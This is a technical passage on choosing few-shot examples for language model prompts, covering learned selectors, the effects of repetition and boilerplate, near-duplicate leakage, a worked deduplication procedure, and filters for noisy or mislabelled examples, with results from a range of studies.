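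Li and colleagues also tested how much the model relied on its recordings by replacing all 20 recordings of a task with those of a different task. Success fell from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 tasks that had been part of the model's training. The choice among recordings of the correct task made a much smaller difference, about 11 points.

The weights for single recordings were unreliable. When the researchers calculated them separately from each half of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. The five top-ranked recordings still did well as a group because errors in individual weights partly cancel out.

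A simpler search achieved much of the same gain. On seven of the tasks, choosing recordings by similarity gave 65.7% success, while the full method gave 77.5% but needed 600 attempts per task. Trying ten random pools ten times each and keeping the best one gave 73.8% with 100 attempts per task. When each pool held ten of 20 recordings, the advantage of choosing by measured usefulness over similarity almost disappeared, partly because any two such pools share many recordings. The results come only from simulations with one version of one model.

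### Predicting which examples will work

Several methods from 2026 train a small program to predict whether examples will help, so the language model doesn't have to be run on many prompts for each new item.

#### Matching labels

Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, study intent classification, the task of deciding what a user wants from a short request. Their method assumes that an example helps if it has the same label as the test item. It compares pairs of labelled requests and fits

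p(same label) = σ(a × word similarity + b × length ratio + c)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each test item it picks the five examples with the highest probabilities. It needs a labelled pool but no runs of the language model.

They compared 12 methods on four datasets and five models, using 1,000 test items per dataset. Some of the results were:

| Model | Task | Random | Diversity | Meta-Sel |
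|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Banking77 (77 intents) | 2.1% | 12.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Banking77 | 60.6% | 73.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Banking77 | 83.9% | 83.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | CLINC150 (150 intents) | 8.0% | 4.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | CLINC150 | 91.6% | 79.5% | 84.6% |

Chance accuracy on Banking77 is 1.3%, so Llama 2 was close to guessing with random examples. If the intents are equally common, five random examples include the correct intent about 6% of the time. The selected examples include it much more often, and the model can then copy the label. The 79-point gain therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 learned to tell the 77 intents apart. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that picks the label by a vote among the selected examples, which would have shown how much the model added.

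In the last row, selection lowered accuracy by 7 points. Wang and Jia suggest that similar requests with different intents, such as setting a reminder and setting a timer, misled a model that could already do the task well.

The trained formula added little to ranking by word similarity. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B on Banking77, word similarity alone scored 91.9% and the full method scored 92.3%. The formula's weight on length was close to zero on all four datasets. Three of the four reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison averaged 61% to 62% on Banking77, about the same as choosing for diversity. The fourth averaged 84.8%, close to Meta-Sel's 86.3%.

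#### Judging whole sets

DiSP, a method from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, makes predictions about whole sets instead of single examples. It works in three stages:

1. Run the language model on each training item with many random sets, and record which sets lead to the right answer.
2. Train one classifier to estimate how difficult an item is, and others, called judges, to predict whether a particular set will work for a particular item.
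3. For each test item, draw random sets until a judge predicts success. If no set passes within a fixed number of tries, use a random one.

If a fraction ρ of all sets would work for an item, the chance that at least one of K random sets works is

1 − (1 − ρ)^K

If ρ is 20%, the chance that at least one set works is 67% with five sets and 89% with ten. A difficult item will therefore often have a working set among those tried, but this helps only if the judge recognises it.

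The first stage also shows how much room there is for selection to help. For Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets on each test item and grouped the items by how often the model succeeded:

| Task | Right with nearly every set | Depends on the set | Wrong with nearly every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| SST-5 (five-way sentiment) | 43.7% | 17.9% | 38.4% |
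| AG News | 81.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| MNLI | 62.9% | 11.2% | 25.8% |

On SST-2, the choice of examples mattered for almost no items, and DiSP improved on random selection by only half a point. Random selection already used one example of each label, which excludes many of the worst sets.

Averaged over the five tasks, DiSP raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 77.8% to 82.9%. BM25 scored 74.8% on Llama and 80.5% on Qwen. Two other trained selectors did slightly worse than random on Llama. The scores are consistent with only about 150 test items per task, so differences of one or two points between methods may be noise.

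The judges are trained on labelled items, so they add knowledge from outside the prompt. A judge may partly learn to classify the test item itself and then accept sets of examples that push the model towards that answer. Like a retriever, it can raise the score without changing what the model can do.

DiSP did less well in a later test by Song and colleagues, who compared it with picking the four nearest examples, using four models and up to 2,000 test items per task. DiSP's average accuracy was 1.2 points higher for one model and 0.2 to 2.4 points lower for the other three. However, they limited DiSP to a pool of 20 examples, which reduces the variety of sets it can draw.

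#### Asking another model

Song and colleagues also propose their own method, in which they retrieve the 20 nearest examples and ask a second model whether each one, with its label, would help to classify the test item. The second model is a decision model, which gives probabilities for a fixed list of options. With four examples, the method raised Qwen3 1.7B's average accuracy over five tasks from 73.4% to 80.0%.

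The decision model behind that result has 4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it helped. It sees both the test item and the example's label, so it may favour examples whose label matches its own prediction for the test item. It also didn't fix Llama 3.2 1B's failure on SST-2, where accuracy with two examples fell from 56.3% to 51.8%.

To reduce computation, Song and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the decision model's ratings. When this network chose four examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 84.0% to 85.8% and Qwen3.8-Flash from 85.6% to 86.6%. All these gains are relative to using the nearest examples, and they did not compare with random ones.

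### Selecting examples for writing training data

The results above come mostly from tasks with a single correct answer. In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) studied text augmentation, in which a language model writes extra training data for a smaller classifier. They started with 20 texts per label, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters paraphrased these or wrote new ones. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the original and added texts and measured its accuracy with an F1 score.

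Researchers compared eight selection strategies with random examples and with no examples. They tested these ten options on eight datasets, using three models and three random seeds, for a total of 72 cases. If all ten options were equally good, each would come first in about seven cases.

| Strategy | Times best, same kind of test data | Times best, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 16 | 8 |
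| No examples | 2 | 7 |
| Examples that a briefly trained model found easier than average | 11 | 8 |
| Most similar examples | 4 | 4 |
| Model-written examples chosen to be dissimilar | 10 | 23 |

Random selection performed best most often on test data of the same kind as the original texts. On data from a different source, the dissimilar model-written examples performed best in 23 cases, but were significantly better than the best baseline in only six of them. That strategy also requires an extra run of the language model to write the candidates.

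Counting how often each strategy came first favours random selection somewhat, because the other first places are divided among eight informed strategies. But the average differences in F1 score support much the same conclusion. Most informed strategies gained little or nothing over the better of the two baselines, and gains with one random seed often became losses with another. Cegin and colleagues therefore recommend random selection as the default for augmentation.

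The small pool may explain part of this result. Each strategy chose five examples per label from about 20 texts, which leaves less room for a good choice than a pool of thousands. The task also makes retrieval less useful than it is in classification, where an example similar to a bank customer's request can supply the right label. Varied training texts have no single right answer, and similar examples may only encourage the model to repeat what the classifier has already seen.

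## Duplicated examples and boilerplate in prompts

An example pool built from real documents usually contains repeated text. A clerk may have entered the same complaint twice, and every email from one company may end with the same confidentiality notice. Selecting examples by similarity can make the repetition worse, unless the method penalises near-copies as maximal marginal relevance does. Repeated text takes up space in the prompt and changes what the model is likely to write next.

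### Why repeated text tends to recur

Each time a phrase recurs in a prompt, a language model becomes more likely to produce it again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with LLaMA 7B, an open base model. After the words "Answer is", the model at first gave "A" a probability of 0.03. When "Answer is A" was repeated several times in the prompt, the probability rose to almost 1. The prompt contained no question, so the rise came from repetition alone.

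They then tested 11 models, with 125 million to 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. Ten repetitions greatly raised the probability of the sentence in every model. Even the random strings reached a probability close to 1, so the effect doesn't require text that makes sense.

Few-shot prompts rarely repeat whole sentences, but their field names and labels recur while the inputs change. To imitate this, Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random sentence fixed and replaced the rest with new random tokens at each repetition. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance between them made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models, especially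 for separated tokens.

The likely cause is that ordinary text repeats itself. Yan and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained to predict such text makes fewer errors if it predicts repetition.

### How repetition teaches formats and unwanted answers

Yan and colleagues also masked parts of real examples to see what the repeated parts contribute. They tested LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Each example had a question, four option letters, the option texts, the marker "Answer:" and the correct letter. Masking the questions and option texts hardly changed the probability that the model would answer with A, B, C or D. That probability fell sharply when they also replaced the option letters and the answer marker in the examples with equivalents.

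The model had therefore learned from the repeated parts which answers were allowed. This test measured whether the model gave a valid letter, but not whether the letter was correct.

A similar test used school maths problems whose worked solutions all began "Let's think step by step." The examples made the model likely to begin with the same phrase. Masking the questions reduced this effect, and also masking the line break before the phrase removed nearly all of what remained. Line breaks can therefore be an important part of the format, so a cleaning program shouldn't remove them from the finished prompt.

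The same process can teach an unwanted answer. Yan and colleagues added a polite stock phrase, such as "Please kindly provide your answer.", to every example whose correct answer was D. They then added the phrase to all the test items, where it carried no information. These are the percentages of test items that the model answered correctly:

| Examples | Answer is D, no phrase | Answer is D, with phrase | Answer is A–C, no phrase | Answer is A–C, with phrase |
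|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3% | 49.5% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 59.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 61.6% | 64.4% | 63.5% |

With examples in the prompt, the phrase raised accuracy on questions whose answer was D by 2 to 4 points and lowered it on the others by 1 to 3. The four answers were equally common in the test, so overall accuracy changed by less than a point, which hid the shift.

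Repeating the answer itself had a much larger effect. Yan and colleagues rearranged the options so that D was correct in all five examples. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 77.2% on questions whose answer was D, and fell from 64.4% to 58.1% on the others. This is the majority label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. The overall score again barely moved, from 63.2% to 62.8%, so accuracy is worth checking separately for each answer.

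### The same example more than once

An exact copy of an example adds no information, but the model may still treat it as more evidence. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, two reviews that fit a rival task raised that task's weight from 20% to 50%. One such review and its copy would have the same effect if the model treated them as independent evidence. A copy can also unbalance the labels, for instance when a second copy of a positive review replaces a negative one.

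Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MIR-Bench*, measured what happens when copies fill a long prompt. Their benchmark gives a model pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function and asks for the output of a new input. They began with 16 examples and lengthened the prompt to as many as 2,048 in three ways:

- They added new examples of the same function.
- They repeated one example up to 2,033 times and showed the other 15 once each.
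- They repeated all 16 examples up to 128 times each.

They tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Prompts with new examples generally did better than prompts of the same length padded with copies. The gap grew as prompts became longer, then shrank beyond 512 examples. It also shrank for the Gemini models, which can read far longer prompts, so limits on prompt length weren't the only cause. The researchers suggest that too many different examples can distract a model. Mistral Large 2 gained almost nothing from new examples at any length.

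Repeating all 16 examples was generally no better than repeating one, even though the other 15 then made up less than 1% of the longest prompts. The models could apparently still find those 15 among the copies. In this kind of task, each input usually has its own output, so copying the most frequent output would rarely give the right answer. In a sentiment task with only two answers, 2,033 copies of one example could matter much more, but the experiment doesn't test that.

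When a model writes free text, repeated examples can lead it to copy them. Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie to write a fictional character's next line in a Chinese conversation. In one set-up, every example had the same character and conversation as the test item, and only the replies differed. Each conversation had five human-written replies, so any prompt with more than five examples had to repeat some of them. As the number of examples grew, the generated replies became more like the human ones until they were complete copies, which the researchers confirmed by reading the output.

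That is an extreme case, because the copied reply also fitted the conversation perfectly. The model might be less likely to copy a reply repeated in examples about other conversations. Even so, in free-text tasks, repeated outputs are a bigger risk than repeated inputs, because they appear in the same position as the text the model has to write.

### When repetition helps

Repeating an example can also raise accuracy. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) tested repetition in *VL-ICL Bench* with Qwen-VL-Chat, an older model that reads images and text. In one task, the model learns invented names, such as "dax", for two kinds of object. In another, it has to work out from the examples that it should count objects of a given type. In a third, it infers what a question mark stands for in sums such as "1 ? 3 = 4".

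| Task | Different examples | Each shown once | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 1 | 0.5% | 41.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Naming | 4 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Counting | 1 | 29.8% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 19.5% |
| Counting | 2 | 25.3% | 30.5% | 32.5% | 31.5% |
| Sums | 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

In the naming task, one example shown three times worked about as well as four different ones. Zong and colleagues suggest that repetition strengthened the link between the object and its invented name, whereas a task like the sums needs varied examples.

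A model that always answered with one of the two invented names would score about 50% without recognising anything, so most of the rise from 0.5% to 62.5% could have come just from learning to use those names. The counting results are too inconsistent to support a general rule, since repetition lowered accuracy with one example and raised it with two.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, repeat examples on purpose. A model processes its prompt from left to right, so later examples can't affect how it processes the first one. With four examples, they use the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, so that each of the last four comes after a copy of the other three.

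But the copies let the model take a shortcut. When it reaches the second copy of example 2, the answer is already in the prompt, so it can repeat that answer without working out how inputs relate to labels. Gong and colleagues prevent this by limiting what each part of the prompt can attend to. Each of the last four examples can attend to one copy of each of the other three, but not to its own earlier copy. The test item can attend only to the last four examples, so no example counts twice in the answer.

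They tested this on six classification tasks and replaced the labels with unrelated words, so that the models had to learn the labels from the examples:

| Method | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Each example once | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeated examples | 54.0% | 60.2% |
| Repeated examples with restricted attention | 56.6% | 65.0% |

Repetition alone helped the larger model little, raising accuracy on two of the six tasks and slightly lowering it on the other four. Most of the gain came from restricting attention, which users of commercial models can't normally do.

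With simple repetition, LLaMA 65B's accuracy on SST-2 fell by 12 points when the number of different examples rose from 24 to 30, and by another 25 points when it reached 40. The version with restricted attention had no such losses. Gong and colleagues attribute the losses to the shortcut and also to the length of the prompt, since repetition turns 40 examples into 79.

Deliberate repetition is therefore worth testing on a development set, like any other change to the prompt. Accidental copies give extra weight to examples that nobody chose to emphasize, so it makes sense to remove them by default.

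### Boilerplate shared by the examples

Some repetition in a prompt is useful. Field names such as "Input:", option letters and answer markers recur in every example, and the masking tests show that the model learns the format from them. Boilerplate is stock text that recurs across documents and contains no information about the task, such as a legal notice, page header or email signature. Its likely effect depends on where it appears.

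If a stock phrase appears mainly in examples with one label, it can push the model towards that label. Yan, Xu and colleagues tested this case. It could easily arise by accident, for instance if one department handles all the complaints and adds its own footer to every message.

The effects of boilerplate in other positions are inferred from the repetition mechanism, not measured. If the same notice appears in every input, it doesn't favour any label, so its main drawback is the space it takes up. A retriever may also match texts by their notices instead of their content. If every example output ends with the same line, such as an invitation to visit a website, the model will probably learn to end its own answers that way, just as the models in the maths test learned to write "Let's think step by step."

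In free-text tasks, a phrase should recur in the example outputs only if it would also belong in the answer to a new test item.

### How much of an example a model needs

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, a study from September 2026, removed text from an example prompt to find out how much of it was necessary. The task was to turn requests for Python programs into numbered requirements and a logical formula, such as P1 → (C1 ∧ C2). They used delta debugging, a method from software testing that works as follows:

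1. Split the prompt into pieces.
2. Test whether one piece alone, or the prompt without one piece, still gives the same output as the full prompt.
3. If so, keep the shorter version and repeat.
4. If not, split the text into smaller pieces and try again, until no single piece can go.

They tested the method on six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two settings for output randomness. On average, it removed 65.3% of the characters while preserving the output. The figure ranged from 38.4% for Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

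The method removed 72.6% of the notes explaining how one request related to the previous one, but only 42.6% of the identifiers, such as "P1". This fits the masking results, in which short repeated markers accounted for much of the effect. But the removal rates varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the parts is approximate.

The test was also very narrow, with a single example prompt of 1,749 characters and two test inputs, each containing two programming requests. It used the same two inputs to choose which cuts to keep and to measure the result, so the shortened prompts may work on those inputs but fail on others.

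Later runs suggest that some of the cuts went too far. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times with randomness set to zero, and only four of the six models matched the full prompt every time. They also gave each model the prompts shortened for the other five. Of these 30 combinations, 22 produced output in the right form, but the prompt shortened for Qwen2.5 32B didn't work with any other model.

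The study shows that much of a prompt can have no effect on a model's output for particular inputs. It doesn't show that removing two-thirds of an ordinary example is safe, or that shorter examples give better answers.

### A near-duplicate of the test item in the pool

A near-duplicate is a text that differs from another only in small details. If the pool of examples contains a near-duplicate of a test item, the near-duplicate's label is probably the right answer to that item. A similarity search will usually find the near-duplicate and so put the answer in the prompt.

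Suppose a fraction d of the test items have a near-duplicate in the pool, the retriever always finds it, and the model always copies its label. If the labels match and the true accuracy on other items is s, the measured score is

d + (1 − d) × s

When d is 20%, a model that only guesses between two labels scores 60% instead of 50%. Random selection is much less exposed to this problem, because five examples drawn from a pool of 1,000 include any particular text only 0.5% of the time.

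In free text, this overlap can make poor answers look good. When Pu and colleagues gave the models examples with the same conversation as the test item, the replies came from the set of human-written replies that they also used for scoring. The scores below are for prompts with five examples, so none of the replies had to repeat:

| Model | Examples | Similarity to human replies | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
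| GPT-3.5 | Random | 0.277 | 0.160 |
| GPT-3.5 | Same conversation | 0.286 | 0.094 |
| Ernie | Random | 0.269 | 0.487 |
| Ernie | Same conversation | 0.330 | 0.340 |

The examples that revealed the reference replies raised similarity and lowered quality. A researcher who measured only similarity would have picked the worse prompt. The quality score is imperfect, since it comes from a trained model whose ratings correlate only 0.38 with experts' ratings. But GPT-4's quality score also fell, from 0.235 to 0.193.

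Overlap is a problem mainly when the aim is to measure ability. A help desk that receives the same question every week has good reason to retrieve last week's answer. Researchers designing a test can exclude the overlap in advance. *MIR-Bench*, for instance, discarded functions whose test inputs also appeared among the examples or repeated one another.

### A cleaning procedure

Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, describe a typical cleaning sequence for news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States. They removed articles that failed basic criteria such as word count, then near-duplicate copies, and finally adverts, readers' letters and other non-editorial text. They used the remaining 3,314 articles to compare human coders with language models.

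The same steps work for an example pool. Take five emails to a shop:

| Email | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. | Complaint |
| B | the kettle arrived with a cracked lid | Complaint |
| C | The kettle arrived with a cracked lid today. | Complaint |
| D | Do you ship kettles to Norway? | Question |
| E | Can I return a gift without a receipt? | Question |

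Every email also ends with the line "This email is confidential and meant only for the addressee." The test item is "Can I return a gift without the receipt?", followed by the same line.

1. **Normalise.** Make a copy of each text for comparison, in lower case and without punctuation or extra spaces. Keep the original for the prompt.
2. **Drop exact copies.** A and B are now identical, so keep A. If two identical texts have different labels, find out which label is right before dropping either.
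3. **Strip common lines.** The confidentiality notice appears in every email, so remove it from the originals and the copies. Do this before adding field names such as "Input:", or the program will remove those too.
4. **Compare the remaining texts.** C is almost the same as A, so drop it.
5. **Compare the pool with the test items.** E is almost the same as the test item, so take it out of the pool.
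6. **Read what remains.** Only A and D are left, with one example of each label.

Steps 4 and 5 need a measure of overlap. A common choice is to list every run of three consecutive words in each text and calculate the Jaccard overlap of the two lists:

J = number of runs found in both texts / number of different runs found in either

A has five such runs and C has the same five plus one more, so their overlap is 5/6, or 0.83. E and the test item share four of their eight distinct runs, so their overlap is 0.50. A and D share none, so their overlap is 0.

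Stripping the notice before this comparison makes a big difference because the notice contains eight three-word runs. If it had stayed in, the unrelated emails A and D would have shared 8 of 21 distinct runs, an overlap of 0.38 instead of 0. That is not far below the 0.50 for E and the test item.

These tools come from work on removing duplicates from training data, where the collections are much larger. A pool of 10,000 texts has about 50 million pairs. At that size, a technique called MinHash can estimate the overlap between texts from short summaries of each one, instead of comparing every pair in full.

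No single threshold works for every pool. Changing one word can affect three runs, which is a large share of the runs in a short text, so short texts need a lower threshold or shorter runs. The measure also misses paraphrases. "Could I send back a present if I lost the receipt?" means much the same as the test item but shares no run of three words with it. Comparing embeddings can catch such cases.

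A high overlap can also be misleading. The film reviews beginning "I can say, given my experience" and "I can't say, given my experience" have an overlap of 0.64, but their opposite labels are both correct. Such a pair can be very useful because it shows the model which detail matters, so it is better to have a person read near-duplicates with different labels than to let a program delete them.

Removing only the lines that are common across all emails can miss the most harmful boilerplate. If a footer appears in 30% of all emails but in every complaint, a rule that strips lines found in more than half of the emails will leave it in. Counting how often each line appears under each label will reveal it.

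For a test with many items, it helps to report the score with and without the items that had a match in the pool. In free-text tasks, searching for long runs of words that appear in both the outputs and the examples will show whether the model is still copying.

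## Noisy examples and how to filter them

An example can be noisy in two ways. Its output may be wrong, as when "What is the capital of Norway?" is paired with "Stockholm". Or its input may contain text irrelevant to the task, such as a sentence about the weather in an arithmetic problem. The two problems need different filters, because a search for wrong answers won't find irrelevant text, and tools that strip duplicates and stock text won't detect wrong answers.

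### Wrong outputs in generation tasks

Random labels lowered most models' scores by only a few points in the classification tests by Min and colleagues. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested whether wrong examples have as little effect when models write their answers instead of choosing a label. They used Llama 2 7B on six tasks: two sets of factual questions, two of reading comprehension and two that turn English requests into code. They replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the outputs in the example pool with wrong ones, then selected examples as if the pool were clean.

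The wrong outputs were either unrelated ones taken from a different task or plausible ones, which were related but incorrect answers written by GPT-4. For a question about the smallest unit of an organ, where the right answer is "cells", "Earth" is an unrelated error and "tissues" is a plausible one. The paper calls the first type "irrelevant noise", a term that here refers to a wrong output, not extra text in the input.

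These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Selection | Clean pool | 20% unrelated | 40% unrelated | 60% unrelated | 60% plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.51 | 10.97 | 7.37 | 4.23 | 6.40 |
| Most similar | 20.25 | 13.95 | 9.97 | 5.90 | 8.50 |

Selecting examples by similarity added 5.7 points in the clean pool but only 1.7 in the worst one. A retriever compares inputs, so it can't detect a wrong output attached to a very similar question.

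Adding more examples didn't make up for noisy ones. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, random selection from a clean pool scored 45.07 with two examples and 58.70 with eight. When 60% of the pool had unrelated outputs, the score fell from 27.60 with two examples to 11.03 with eight.

Plausible errors usually lowered scores less. On the two code tasks, scores with randomly selected examples fell by less than 2 points even when 60% of the examples had wrong outputs. Those tasks use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference, so a wrong command with the right structure can still get much of the credit.

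### Why classification may tolerate errors better

Even a randomly chosen sentiment label shows the model which answers are allowed, because it is still "positive" or "negative". Comparing label probabilities also forces the model to choose one of them. A factual question has no fixed list of answers, so the model is free to copy an example's output even when that output comes from another task and misrepresents the kind of answer to give. In an illustration by Gao and colleagues, Llama 2 had to name the smallest units of living things after seeing an example about organs. It answered "Earth" when the example's output was "Earth", and "tissues" when it was "tissues".

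The contrast with classification is partly unfair, though, because an unrelated output is less like a random label than like the random English words that Min and colleagues also tried as labels. With direct scoring, those words did more damage than random labels. Plausible errors are more like random labels, and at a rate of 60% they still cut the Natural Questions score by more than half.

Wrong labels also do more harm in classification when the examples resemble the test item. Gao and colleagues added wrong labels to SST-2 and AG News and tested GPT-Neo. Accuracy barely fell with randomly selected examples, but it fell significantly with the most similar ones.

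*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) measured how wrong labels in the example pool affect models that choose from a fixed list of options, using nearest-neighbour examples. When 30% of the pool had wrong labels drawn at random, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. When each wrong label came from the three classes nearest to the right one, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, and the examples no longer clearly beat a prompt without any. On two of the datasets, mislabelling half the pool lowered accuracy by 10.2 points with random errors and 19.3 points with easily confused ones.

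The paper explains such losses with a simple model. Each option's score combines its log-probability without examples and a count of the examples that carry its label, with more similar examples counting for more. A wrong label therefore removes support from the right option and gives it to a rival. Suppose three equally similar examples all have the right label:

| Change | Right option | Rival A | Rival B |
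|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete two examples | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relabel two, one to each rival | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relabel two, both to rival A | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only the last change makes a wrong label more probable than the correct one. This is more likely when labels are easily confused, because the errors are concentrated in a few similar classes. Those classes probably also start with a higher probability than the rest.

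No error rate is safe for every task. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that accuracy held up while fewer than about 40% of the examples were wrong, then dropped rapidly. On Natural Questions, an error rate of only 20% lowered random selection's score by a quarter.

### Local perplexity ranking

Gao and colleagues also propose a filter that needs no labelled errors and no training. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

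perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it gave each a probability of 1/4. An example with a wrong output tends to have higher perplexity, because words like "organ" and "Earth" rarely occur together in this way.

Picking the examples with the lowest perplexity is a crude filter, because some subjects are harder to predict than others. A correct answer to a mathematical question can have higher perplexity than a wrong answer to an everyday one. Local perplexity ranking therefore compares each example only with others like it:

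1. Select candidate examples by any method, such as random selection or similarity.
2. For each candidate, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool by comparing embeddings.
3. Calculate the perplexity of the candidate and its neighbours, each with its input and output joined together, and rank the five from lowest to highest.
4. Divide the candidate's rank by five. If the result is below 0.5, keep the candidate.
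5. Otherwise, replace it with its nearest neighbour that does pass.

Counting ranks from 1, only the first two of the five pass. Here is an invented case:

| Example | Output | Perplexity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: capital of Norway | Bicycle | 31 | 5 |
| Nearest neighbour: capital of Sweden | Stockholm | 9 | 2 |
| Second: capital of Denmark | Copenhagen | 8 | 1 |
| Third: capital of Finland | Oslo | 14 | 4 |
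| Fourth: capital of Iceland | Reykjavik | 11 | 3 |

The method replaces the Norwegian example with the Swedish one. The Icelandic example would also fail if it were the candidate, even though it is correct. A fixed cut-off always rejects three of the five, so it replaces many good examples when the pool is clean. This may be why the filter sometimes lowered scores slightly on clean pools, for instance from 20.25 to 19.19 for similarity selection on Natural Questions.

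In noisy pools, it recovered part of the loss:

| Task and selection | Clean pool, no filter | 60% unrelated, no filter | 60% unrelated, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, random | 14.51 | 4.23 | 8.87 |
| Natural Questions, most similar | 20.25 | 5.90 | 9.64 |
| SciQ (science questions), random | 68.15 | 28.21 | 42.00 |
| SciQ, most similar | 68.62 | 29.31 | 48.06 |

Even in the best of these cases, the filter recovered only about half of the performance lost to the errors. The method of finding neighbours also matters somewhat. When Gao and colleagues matched them by shared words, using BM25, the score for random selection on Natural Questions recovered only to 7.51.

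The method assumes that most examples in the pool are correct and that similar examples are about equally hard to predict. At a 60% error rate, the first assumption is false. If errors are scattered at random, about a third of groups of five contain fewer than two correct examples, so at least one wrong example passes the filter no matter how good the ranking is. At a 20% error rate, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups.

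The global method takes the examples with the lowest perplexity from a large set of candidates, while the local method compares neighbours. Averaged over the tasks and selection methods, the local method scored higher in a clean pool, with 42.97 against 40.74. When 60% of the outputs were unrelated, the global method scored higher, with 30.17 against 27.86, but it took about six times as long.

Real errors are often less scattered than these artificial ones. If one annotator misunderstood a whole category of questions, neighbouring examples would share the mistake, and the one that differs might be the only correct example. Plausible errors are also harder to catch because their perplexity is closer to that of correct answers. Reading a sample of the rejected examples takes little effort and is a check for both problems.

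### Filtering wrong labels

For classification, one can look for examples that would harm a model trained on them. Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, do this with a small model, RoBERTa, which they fine-tune on the pool. An influence function estimates how much giving one example slightly more weight in that training would reduce the loss on validation cases:

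influence of example i ≈ g_valᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the example, g_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation cases, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Training on a mislabelled example usually makes the small model worse on the validation cases, so the example gets a low or negative influence score. The scores are approximate because the formula is exact only for models simpler than neural networks.

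They flipped 20% of the labels in four two-way classification tasks and tested a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. One filter removed the 10% of the pool that looked most harmful and then picked the most similar examples. Another kept the whole pool but ranked it by a combined score,

score = 0.5 × influence + 0.5 × similarity

with both parts rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average accuracy over four tasks |
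|---|---|
| Random examples, whole pool | 74.3% |
| Most similar, whole pool | 74.1% |
| Most similar, after removing a random 10% | 73.7% |
| Most similar, after removing the 10% with the worst influence | 73.8% |
| Influence and similarity combined | 77.0% |

Removing the suspected errors worked no better than removing examples at random. Askari and colleagues suggest that some of the discarded examples were useful despite their labels. Even a perfect filter that removes 10% of the pool can catch only half of the wrong labels, which would leave 11% of the remaining examples mislabeled.

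The combined score helped on average, but on QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 67.8%. The gain elsewhere doesn't prove that the method avoided wrong labels, because selecting by influence also favours correctly labelled examples that are especially informative. The results come from one older model, with no measure of variation for the filtered results, so they justify little more than trying to down-weight suspicious examples before deleting them.

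### Irrelevant text in examples and test items

Removing irrelevant text can also backfire, even when the filter works perfectly. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, in many variations, to each of 100 school maths problems. In one problem about buying tickets for fairground rides, the extra sentence gave the distance a neighbour rides to the bus station.

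Researchers tested code-davinci-002 with a single worked example about two girls' apples. The model solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. They then added an irrelevant sentence, "Liz has 4 peaches", to the example without changing its solution.

| Example in the prompt | Altered problems | Ordinary GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.4% | 60.3% |
| With an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% | 59.3% |

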